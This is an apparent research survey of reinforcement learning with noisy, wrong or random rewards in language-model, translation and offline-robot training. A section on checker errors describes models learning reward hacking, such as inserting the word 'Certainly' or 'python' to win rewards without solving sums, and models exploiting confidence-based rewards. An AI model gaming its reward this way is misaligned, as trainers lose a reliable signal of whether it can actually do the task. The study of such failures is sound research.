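If the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct, the checker's mistakes reduce the training signal to J times its full strength. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, prove this scaling for the expected reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, include the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, and find that the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. They then derive how p, the model's chance of getting a question wrong, changes during training:

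dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether wrong answers become more or less common. If J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear, and noise only slows this down. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as it would without noise. If J is zero, the share of wrong answers doesn't change on average, and if J is negative, wrong answers replace correct ones.

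Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They ran unit tests on each program and flipped the verdicts at random, at different rates for correct and wrong programs. The model scored 12.8% before training, and each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
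| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

In every row, the model changed in the predicted direction, but not at the predicted speed. At J = −0.1, the initial push towards wrong answers is less than a tenth as strong as a perfect checker's push towards correct ones. Yet training at J = −0.1 destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, while training with the perfect checker added only eight points. Rad and colleagues suspect that responses cut off at the length limit made J even lower, because those responses automatically earned no reward. It is also easier to break a working program than to repair a faulty one.

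The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting correct ones. When most programs are wrong, accepting 70% of the wrong ones makes the rewards vary more, and the signal weakens because the formula divides by a larger σ. With very large groups, J/σ would be 0.68 for the checker that accepts too much and 1.56 for the one that rejects too much. With the groups of eight in this experiment, the values are closer, at about 0.60 and 0.75, because 73% of the groups under the stricter checker contain no reward.

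These runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy as clean training. It shouldn't if the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because noise weakens the reward signal and the penalty then balances it closer to the starting model. El Mansouri and colleagues used such a penalty in experiments that *Checking the Checkers* summarises, and random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

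### Training with flipped rewards

Much of the optimism about noisy rewards comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), in which Lv, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems. For a random share of the questions, they reversed the reward of every rollout, so that correct answers earned 0 and wrong ones 1. The model started at about 5% on MATH-500 and peaked at 75.85% when no rewards were reversed. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2 overall, it still peaked at 72.02%. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

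The size of the gain is misleading because Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for the same untrained model under a different prompt. Much of the gain probably came from finishing solutions and presenting answers properly. These skills are the same on every question, so the 60% of questions with correct rewards can outweigh the 40% with reversed ones.

The tolerance also depends on the model. Lv and colleagues limit their claim to models with strong reasoning ability. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when rewards were flipped on only 30% of questions. J was 0.4 in that run, so the theory predicts slower learning but not collapse.

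Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for all of a question's rollouts together because they expected flips on individual rollouts to have little effect. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found the opposite on programming tasks, according to *Checking the Checkers*. Flipping the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups of rollouts lowered scores by less than two points, while flipping them for 10% of individual rollouts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

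A trainer who knows the checker's error rates can correct the rewards. Cai and colleagues subtract the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts from each reward, then divide by J. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, so a reward of 1 becomes (1 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. The corrected rewards average 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this rescaling, so Cai and colleagues apply the correction after it. A second version needs only the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, which a small language model can estimate by re-examining a sample of rejections.

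They tested both corrections on six mathematics benchmarks, using several models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the second correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 with a checker that wrongly rejected certain formats, but added only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. Without correction, noise also lowered Llama 3.2 3B's score on a school science test from 73.9% to 43.9%.

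### How wrong the wrong labels were

Shao and colleagues' reward for incorrect labels raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 24.1 points, only five fewer than correct rewards did. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked a random 20 of those labels and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the software had not recognised an equivalent form of the correct answer.

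Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and compared the labels with those lists, using both software and a GPT-5 judge. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. They checked 100 labels by hand and found no remaining errors.

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set of wrong labels, and it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct labels. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. The wrong labels did no better than a reward for boxing an answer, as we would expect if their only useful effect was to encourage finished, readable solutions. The cleaning may not be the only reason the gap widened from five points to nine, because Zhu and Kang also used a learning rate ten times the original.

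Training on wrong labels also did damage that ordinary accuracy doesn't show. The trained model beat the original only at pass@1. With more attempts per question, it fell up to 6.1 points behind, so it could no longer solve some problems that it had previously solved occasionally. The labels were the model's own common mistakes, which made them easy to reproduce. The model's average training reward was 149% higher than with correct labels, and its entropy was lower.

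Zhu and Kang also tried random integers as labels, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This is consistent with the gains from coin-toss rewards, because a coin toss gives every rollout the same chance of reward, whereas a random integer label rewards only rollouts that give that number, which careful solutions almost never do.

Their most practical experiment used human errors. They took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and corrected 372 of the queries. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the corrected set gave 5.7 to 12.1 points more than training on the original.

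*Checking the Checkers* argues that these results don't really conflict with those of Lv and colleagues, because random flips are a different kind of noise from labels that follow the model's own errors. This seems right to me. The correction by Cai and colleagues, which assumes random errors, also failed on the model's own errors, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates.

### Why J fails to predict the spurious gains

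Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when trained with coin-toss rewards and with labels chosen for being wrong. The theory predicts that coin-toss rewards do nothing and that rewards with a negative J make a model worse. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that a strong prior, meaning knowledge and habits from pretraining, can override the effects the J analysis predicts.

One reason is that the equation treats each question separately and classifies responses only as right or wrong. In a real model, an update on one question affects the answers to all the others. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and the trainer rewards a boxed 10. The update makes 10 more likely on that question, but on other questions it mainly strengthens the habit of finishing a solution and boxing the result. The test contains only other questions, so the score can rise even though J was negative throughout training.

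This also explains why Rad and colleagues saw a collapse at J = −0.1. Their noisy checker accepted 50% of correct programs and 60% of wrong programs of every kind, including gibberish, so it did not reward complete programs more than gibberish.

The equation also leaves out clipping and curvature, whose effects are much smaller than the main effect when the learning rate is low. When the reward is a coin toss, the main effect is zero and only these small effects remain. Whether they help depends on the model's existing tendencies. Qwen2.5-3B gained just 0.6 points at J = 0 when writing programs, so it apparently had no useful tendency to strengthen in that task.

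### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors in the reward from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the question or response. A model may therefore learn to trigger the systematic errors.

Suppose a model gets 20% of its sums right. A checker accepts every correct answer, but also any response that contains a certain word, which appears in 10% of responses. J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, is 0.9, which looks excellent. But a response with the word always earns a reward of 1, while a response without it earns 1 only 20% of the time. Training therefore makes the word more common until every response contains it. Then the checker accepts everything, J is zero and the updates stop. This is reward hacking, because the reward has reached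 its maximum without the model learning to add. A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random would do less harm, even though its J would be only 0.5.

Egashira and colleagues tested such errors on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo 3 7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With a correct checker, both models went from about 20% to 90%. The different errors had very different effects:

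| Error in the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects everything in English | A longer delay, then learning |
| Accepts answers that are roughly right | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | Accuracy stops rising too early |
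| Accepts any response with "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

When a checker wrongly rejects correct answers, a model can often work around it and still learn the task. For example, when the checker rejected answers in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese. Accepting wrong answers is more dangerous because the model can then earn the reward without solving the problem.

The two words had different effects because of what usually came with them. "Certainly" opened otherwise normal solutions, whereas "python" came with a program and an invented output. To measure this, Egashira and colleagues average the advantage that responses containing the word would get from a perfect checker. If the word is common and this average is negative, accuracy collapses. If the average is positive, accuracy rises for a while and then stalls. A rare word with a negative average tends to disappear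 before it can do harm.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when Shao and colleagues rewarded responses containing the word "python", even though the reward did not depend on whether the answers were correct. The model was much more accurate with code than in prose, so answers containing the word were more likely to be correct.

A checker's initial error rate can therefore be a poor predictor of training results. Egashira and colleagues modified the checker that accepted roughly correct answers so that it accepted errors on only one side of the true value. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the results were worse, probably because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate every sum.

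Lv and colleagues found that a systematic reward that helps at first can later stop helping. Their reward ignored the answers and gave 0.025 for each of 40 phrases such as "First I need to", up to a maximum of 1. Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500, then declined as it kept reconsidering finished solutions until it reached its output limit. The peak is weaker evidence than they claim that reinforcement learning teaches a model little new knowledge. They had chosen the phrases from the output of a model trained on correct rewards, so the list carried some information about correctness.

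### Using the majority answer as the label

The majority-vote reward in test-time reinforcement learning is informative only if the model's common answers tend to be right. According to *Checking the Checkers*, only 37% of the majority labels in the original *TTRL* experiments were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. The 92% is partly misleading, because even a wrong majority label correctly gives 0 to every other wrong answer. Suppose three of 16 rollouts answer 10, one gives the correct answer, 12, and the other twelve all give different wrong answers. The majority label is 10. Those twelve rollouts rightly earn 0, so 75% of the rewards are correct. But J is −0.2, because the only correct rollout earns nothing and three of the 15 wrong ones earn 1.

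Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied when the vote picks a wrong answer. They sampled 64 responses per question and grouped the answers by frequency. Frequent answers were mostly correct and rare ones mostly wrong. Answers of medium frequency were unpredictable, and they caused most of the wrong rewards, because an answer can win with a small share of the vote if the rest is split among many answers.

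GRPO then gives these doubtful labels extra weight. If 24 of 32 rollouts agree with the label, each of them gets an advantage of +0.58, but if only four agree, each gets +2.65. The larger advantage makes sense with an answer key, where a rare success is valuable, but when the label comes from a vote, low agreement means that the model's answers vary widely. The effect on the whole group is smaller than the effect on each rollout, because the four larger advantages add up to 10.6 and the 24 smaller ones to 13.9. Removing GRPO's normalisation of advantages raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500 and from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024.

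Yu and colleagues propose three changes. They drop the answers of medium frequency, replace the advantages with a fixed +1 or −1, and finally fine-tune the model on responses that match its new majority answer. The table adds these changes one at a time and gives average scores on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500:

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary method | Medium answers dropped | Fixed advantages | Fine-tuning |
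|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.0 | 45.9 | 46.1 | 47.0 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.4 | 40.3 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 25.5 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 39.7 | 39.8 |

Dropping the medium-frequency answers clearly helped only Llama. The largest improvement, on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, came from fine-tuning, which still relies on majority answers. So Yu and colleagues have good evidence about which labels are unreliable, but weaker evidence that these labels are what limits the method's performance.

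Llama also gained ten points from the ordinary method, although Shao and colleagues had found few gains outside the Qwen family. Yu and colleagues had lowered the learning rate for Llama, which suggests that poor tuning caused some of the earlier failures.

### Rewarding confidence

A trainer can also reward the model for being confident, without taking a vote. In the simplest version, entropy minimisation, the reward is log π(y | x), the log-probability the model assigns to its own response. Raising the average reward is then the same as lowering policy entropy.

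Suppose a model answers 12 on 60% of attempts and 10 on the rest. Minimising entropy makes it answer 12 every time. If 12 is correct, accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, and if 10 is correct, it falls from 40% to zero. The reward is the same in both cases. Across many questions, accuracy rises only if the model's most common answers are right often enough, and the model also stops giving the less common answers that were correct.

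A model can also hack a reward based on its own confidence. Each additional token can only lower a response's total log-probability, so a very short response can score better than a full solution. Averaging over tokens removes this incentive, but then repetitive text can score well because it is easy to predict.

Majority votes and confidence rewards tend to fail in longer training. In work covered in *Checking the Checkers*, He and colleagues found that training on a large set of questions eventually collapsed with every reward of this kind they studied, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the training reward kept rising. In another team's experiment, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The runs by Shao and colleagues were a much easier test because they lasted 300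 steps and used labels fixed in advance.

The best way to measure confidence is unclear. One team used self-certainty, a score based on the model's token probabilities. When a frozen copy of the starting model computed this score, the trained model learned to exploit the score near step 100. Scoring with the current model kept working for the full 150 steps, but it collapsed in other teams' longer runs.

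The damage may not show in average accuracy. Lin and colleagues pooled the results of majority-vote training on three models and found that the models had lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and had newly learned to solve only 0.7%, although pass@1 stayed flat or rose.

A little outside information can help a lot. When one team accepted a majority answer only if a formal proof confirmed it, training worked as well as with an answer key. Another team prevented collapse by adding correct labels for a deliberately chosen 20% of the problems, while the same number of labels on randomly chosen problems did not prevent it.

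## Earlier cases in machine translation and offline reinforcement learning

Years before the experiments on Qwen, a translation system improved about as much with a constant reward as with one that measured translation quality. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) first trained the system on human translations between German and English, then continued with REINFORCE. They based the reward on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one. This training raised the system's BLEU score on a test set from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated it with a reward of 1 for every translation, the score rose to 30.72.

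*Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, reports that reinforcement learning rarely improved strong translation systems by much, and that one team's gains in BLEU did not show up when people judged the translations.

### Why a constant reward changes anything

REINFORCE changes the parameters in proportion to r · ∇log P(y), where y is the sampled token and r its reward. If r is always 1, every sampled token gets a push up. Averaged over all the tokens the model might have sampled, these pushes cancel:

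Σ P(y) · ∇log P(y) = ∇ Σ P(y) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1.

Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 80% and another 20%. Sampling the likely word might raise its probability to 83%, and sampling the other word might lower the likely word's probability to 64%. The likely word's probability barely changes on average, but it rises in four cases out of five. During training, the system rarely samples from the same sentence opening more than a handful of times, so in most contexts it samples only the likely word, and that word's probability rises.

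Choshen and colleagues call the result the peakiness effect, because probability becomes more concentrated on the tokens that were already likely. When they applied a single constant-reward update to each of 10,000 distributions from a real translation model, average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85. In the full translation system it fell from 3.45 to 2.82, but that was after training with the BLEU reward, not the constant one.

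They also doubted that the real reward could have had much effect in the time available. In a simulation with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, the correct token received a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were initially most likely received 1, and the rest received 0. The correct token became the most likely within 100,000 steps only if it started as the second most likely. In the real system, when the model's first choice was wrong, the correct token ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

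But peakiness does not fully explain the higher score. If every distribution only became sharper, the ranking of tokens would stay the same, and a system that always chose the top token would produce the same translations as before. Either some rankings must have changed, or the system must have compared whole sentences and chosen differently among them.

The stopping rule also brought information about quality into the constant-reward run. Choshen and colleagues ended training when BLEU on a separate development set had not risen for ten evaluations in a row. If this rule keeps the best model, as early stopping usually does, even a model that drifts at random can improve slightly. However, they report that the improvement was very stable across trials and pretrained models, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

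### When the translation reward did matter

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the test in two situations. In one, they pretrained the model on the same dataset that they later used for reinforcement learning. In the other, they pretrained it on a different dataset, so it had to adapt to unfamiliar text. Their BLEU scores were:

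| Training | Same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |

Minimum risk training samples several translations per sentence and compares them with each other, much as GRPO does. On the new dataset it added 6.7 points, while the constant reward added nothing. The constant reward made translations worse at the usual learning rate, so the 20.35 in its row is presumably the starting model's score. At a lower learning rate, the constant reward produced an average gain of 0.09.

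The constant reward still made the output far more peaked. On the new dataset, it more than doubled the average probability of the top token, a larger rise than any informative reward produced, but the average probability of the correct token fell by 0.12. A more peaked output is therefore not enough to improve a translation system.

The reward mattered most when the model could still learn from it. Allowing negative rewards also helped, because an update could then push the model away from a bad translation. On the new dataset, less exploratory sampling improved results further because the model was less familiar with the text.

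Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest this explains the earlier result. If a model has already learned most of what a dataset can teach it, the real reward adds almost nothing, and a constant reward can easily match it. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the constant reward raised the score by 0.41 points in one study and 0.01 in the other.

Some of the original team later tried to fix the problem with better methods. Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the main obstacle was the large number of possible tokens. They initialised the model's final layer so that it treated similar tokens alike, and reinforcement learning then improved BLEU by an average of 1.5 points.

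### Agents that learn from recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out during training. Each recorded step lists a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that followed. If the agent overestimates an action that is missing from the recordings, nothing corrects the mistake. Most offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions whose consequences the data do not cover.

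In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They tested five algorithms on 15 standard datasets of simulated robots in motion and 15 robot-arm tasks.

One of the robots, the hopper, has a single leg and should move forward as fast as possible without falling. Another, walker2d, has two. The table shows how many steps they lasted on average, out of 1,000, with an algorithm called ATAC:

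| Recordings | Behaviour in the data | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random actions | 22 | 79 | 567 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| Hopper, medium skill | 457 | 808 | 840 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Hopper, mixed skill | 197 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 905 | 909 | 910 |
| Walker2d, medium skill | 840 | 977 | 990 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |

An agent that lasts longer does not necessarily move faster. But in the first, second and fourth rows, agents trained on wrong rewards generally scored well on the true reward too, and a few outscored agents trained on it.

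The fourth column matters because Li and colleagues edited the wrong-reward datasets to remove the steps in which a robot fell. Removing the falls gives the agent information about what to avoid. In the first row, this change alone took the true-reward agent from 79 steps to 567.

Wrong rewards failed in other cases. Attempts by a third robot, halfcheetah, never end early, so all its recordings are equally long. Agents trained on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour, though they still reached expert-level scores when the recordings came from an expert. The true reward also mattered more when the recordings mixed skill levels. Results also depended on the algorithm. On the medium-skill walker2d data, agents trained with one called CQL lasted 991 steps with the true reward but only 105 when every reward was zero.

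### How pessimism can replace a reward

Li and colleagues explain the mechanism with a small grid in which an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. A recording ends when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. The learning algorithm subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n from the value of an action, where n is the number of times the action appears in the data. An action that appears 100 times loses a tenth as much as one that appears once. The algorithm also treats whatever follows the end of a recording as the worst case.

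The agent therefore prefers paths that stay within the data for a long time, and in this grid those paths lead to the key. It found the key with all three wrong rewards. An agent that only imitated the recordings failed because they included many bad attempts.

This also explains how an agent can succeed with negated rewards. The hopper is then penalized for every good step, but the algorithm assigns an even lower value to falling early, because the falls were deleted and falling therefore leads outside the data.

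The theory treats the algorithm as solving a constrained problem: maximise the wrong reward without leaving the data. Apart from some technical assumptions, the guarantee of good performance requires that:

1. The data cover the situations and actions that the best policy would produce.
2. The algorithm is pessimistic enough.
3. Any policy that stays within the data and nearly maximises the wrong reward also does nearly as well as possible on the true reward.

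The third condition, which Li and colleagues call positive data bias, comes close to assuming the conclusion. The more substantial result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps to behaviour covered by the data, whatever the reward. How well it then behaves depends on who collected the data and when they stopped recording.

Li and colleagues estimate the bias by dividing the best achievable score by the difference between it and the lowest of the three wrong-reward scores. If the best achievable score is 100, the bias is 5 when the lowest wrong-reward score is 80 and 1.25 when it is 20.

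The robot experiments used the true reward for tuning. For each dataset and type of reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings that control pessimism and kept the one that performed best on the task. Someone who had only the wrong rewards could not have made that choice. Li and colleagues used new random seeds for the final results, so the scores are not just the luckiest runs.

Other researchers had noticed parts of the effect. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that on many offline benchmarks, replacing every reward with zero or a constant worked about as well as using the true rewards, or better. An earlier version of that research, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), reports a clear exception in a maze where the recorded agent travels to randomly chosen places, because an agent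 that stays close to such data does not learn where to go. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that assigning zero rewards is a practical way to use recordings without reward labels.

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the three wrong rewards to check that a dataset is suitable for testing learned rewards. If an agent trained on the dataset does well even with wrong rewards, any learned reward would look good.

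### How far the comparison with language models goes

In both cases, the information about good behaviour came from something other than the reward. The translation system got it from the distribution learned from human translations, and the robots got it from the recordings, including the decisions about where to cut them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B likewise learned its habits in pretraining. Shao and colleagues cite the translation study among earlier signs that reinforcement learning brings out abilities a model already has.

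The mechanisms don't carry over directly to GRPO. The peakiness effect depends on a reward that is positive on average, which mostly raises the probabilities of sampled tokens. When Choshen and colleagues subtracted a baseline to make the average reward zero, their system stopped learning. GRPO always subtracts the group's average reward as a baseline, so a constant reward would have no effect, and any fall in entropy under random rewards has to come from clipping or curvature.

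The robot result comes from a setting that resembles RLVR even less. In RLVR, a language model learns from its own fresh rollouts, with no fixed dataset to stay within and no penalty for unfamiliar actions. Clipping does not replace these constraints, because the model can still change a lot over hundreds of batches. Li and colleagues contrast their result with online learning, where an agent can explore freely and a wrong reward can lead it to any behavior. Their theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that GRPO will tolerate a random reward.

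The random rewards in the offline reinforcement learning experiments also differ from those in GRPO, where the trainer tosses a new coin for every rollout. Each step in the offline data kept its random reward, so the agent had a fixed, though meaningless, target to maximise.

### Bonuses that are meant to help

Trainers often add a second reward that doesn't measure success. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that an extra reward can help an agent learn faster when success is rare, but that an arbitrary one can change which policy is best.

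Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. The designer gives each situation s a potential Φ(s), which is a rough guess at how promising it is, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount γ makes later rewards count slightly less. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, the intermediate potentials cancel when the bonuses along a path are added up, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. On an endless path the first term vanishes if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The second depends only on where the agent started, so the bonus adds the same amount to every policy's total.

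Suppose an agent starts three steps from a goal, each situation's potential is minus its distance from the goal, and γ is 1. A step forward earns 1 and a step back loses 1. Every route to the goal earns 3 in total, even with detours, so the agent can't increase its total by walking back and forth. But it gets feedback at every step instead of only at the end. How much this speeds up learning depends on the potential, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

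A shaped reward ranks all policies exactly as the original reward does, so it is unhackable in the sense defined by Skalse and colleagues.

Curiosity bonuses reward an agent for reaching situations or trying actions that it has rarely experienced. A common form is proportional to 1/√n, like the pessimistic penalty in the grid example but with the opposite sign. The signs differ because an online agent can try an unfamiliar action and observe the result, whereas an offline agent can't, so it should avoid what its data don't cover. The bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience, so the task reward increasingly influences its behavior.

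A curiosity bonus by itself may correlate with success no better than a coin toss. It differs from a spurious reward because designers add it to a real task reward, so that the agent tries enough things to find the ones that succeed. If they kept only the bonus and the agent still improved at the task, the improvement would be puzzling in much the same way as the gains from random rewards.

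## What a random-reward test can and cannot show about a model

A random-reward run works like the placebo group in a drug trial. The questions, the algorithm and the number of updates stay the same, but the rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Shao and colleagues recommend such runs as a routine control for new training methods. Other researchers have used them to look for hidden abilities in a model or to check whether test questions leaked into its training data. A random-reward run can show that a model improved without learning from the rewards which answers were correct, provided that nobody used the answers to select the result. It is much weaker evidence about where the improvement came from, whether the training data was clean, or what a model can learn from correct rewards.

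### Training without an answer key

Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about correctness. Let R be the reward for a response, C whether the response is correct, X the question, and H everything that has happened in training so far. If a coin toss sets R independently of the question, the response and the history, then

I(R; C | H, X) = 0

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Someone who sees the reward is no better at guessing whether the response was right.

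The theorem also covers the training run as a whole. Suppose a trainer runs the same procedure twice, with the same starting model and random numbers but different answer keys. The two models start out identical, so they write identical responses. The coin tosses that decide the rewards are also the same, so the models are still identical after the update. The same argument applies to every later step. Both runs end with the same model, so the model can't have learned anything from the key.

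Updates from random rewards can still push a model in a consistent direction, for example through clipping. The theorem rules out only the answer key as the source of that direction.

A format reward and a majority-vote reward would also pass the key-swapping test, because neither uses an answer key. But both can correlate with correctness (a model's most common answer, for example, is often right), so they don't satisfy the equation above. The incorrect-label reward fails both conditions, because Shao and colleagues used the stored answers to ensure its labels were wrong.

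### How choosing the best run brings the answers back

The proof no longer holds if anyone uses correct answers to choose the random seed, the checkpoint or when to stop training. Suppose two random-reward runs produce models that give different answers to a question, 10 and 12. If the researcher publishes whichever model matches the answer key, the published model depends on the key even though neither training run used it.

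Mao and colleagues show that choosing one of N models reveals at most log₂ N bits about the answer key, which is one bit for two models and three bits for eight. This bound does not limit how much the choice can improve performance, because one bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a useless one.

They ran random-reward training 32 times from the last mid-training checkpoint of OLMo 2, which scored 20.5% on new arithmetic problems before training. The table shows how large the effect can be. It gives the score a researcher would report, on average, after doing fewer runs and keeping only the best, calculated from the 32 final scores.

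| Runs | Average score of the best run | Apparent change | Most information in the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0% | −6.5 | 0 bits |
| 4 | 34.2% | +13.7 | 2 bits |
| 8 | 48.4% | +27.9 | 3 bits |
| 16 | 65.9% | +45.4 | 4 bits |
| 32 | 78.0% | +57.5 | 5 bits |

The training usually made this model worse, yet a researcher who kept the best of four runs would typically report a healthy gain.

The winning model is better at these problems. A score of 78% on 200 questions has a standard error of about three points, so luck in the test explains little of the improvement. But the researcher used the answers to select that model. Starting eight new runs from the winner, keeping the best, and repeating this many times would be a crude form of evolution that learns a few bits of information from the answer key each round.

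Using test scores to decide when to stop training also uses the answer key. In one run, accuracy reached 86.0% at step 300 but ended at 22.5% at step 500. A researcher who stopped at step 300 because the test score peaked there would have used the key, but one who had decided on 300 steps in advance would not.

Earlier decisions can also depend on the answers. Mao and colleagues chose a learning rate after exploratory runs that they scored with correct answers, and they acknowledge that the theorem does not remove this influence, since it applies only once the procedure is fixed. Reporting the mean over all runs at a step count chosen beforehand avoids the selection problem, and choosing the settings on a different task would reduce the remaining influence.

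### Whether the ability was already there

Even if the rewards taught the model nothing about correct answers, its improvement may not show that it could already solve the problems. Researchers who study how language models work internally have argued over a similar inference for years.

Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations while the model stays unchanged. A probe might learn to predict whether each word in a sentence is a noun or a verb. If it succeeds, the activations may encode parts of speech. But the probe was trained on labelled examples, so it may simply have learned the task from them.

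Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control for this. They give each distinct word a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Since the labels have nothing to do with language, only the probe can learn them. The measure of interest is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

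On parts of speech, simple linear probes were more selective than larger networks with similar accuracy.

Other researchers soon questioned the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives a word like "love" one label everywhere, although it can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy is then pure memorisation, which makes the control very unlike a real language task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how much effort the probe needs as well as its final accuracy. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. This small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, though another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random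 labels must come from the probe alone.

Researchers still use control probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the real labels among internal states from the same position in a model's reasoning. Probes trained on the real labels scored higher than those trained on the shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When this gap, called selectivity, is small, it is unclear what a probe has picked up, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

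Mao and colleagues present random-reward training as a way to avoid one part of this dispute. A model can't learn a task from labels it never receives, so those labels can't explain any improvement.

Randomness plays a different role in the two methods, however. A control probe has to predict the random labels themselves, so a high score is a warning that the probe can memorise. After random-reward training, researchers test the model on correct answers, and a high score needs an explanation other than the rewards. Several are available:

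- The training prompt tells the model what kind of task to attempt and how to answer.
- The model learns to finish its solution, state its answer clearly, or stop before inventing another question.
- The model recalls a memorised answer more often.
- The model gives its most common answer more consistently.

None of these requires a new ability, but some don't show that the model could already solve the problems either. A model can recall the answer to a MATH-500 problem without being able to solve such problems.

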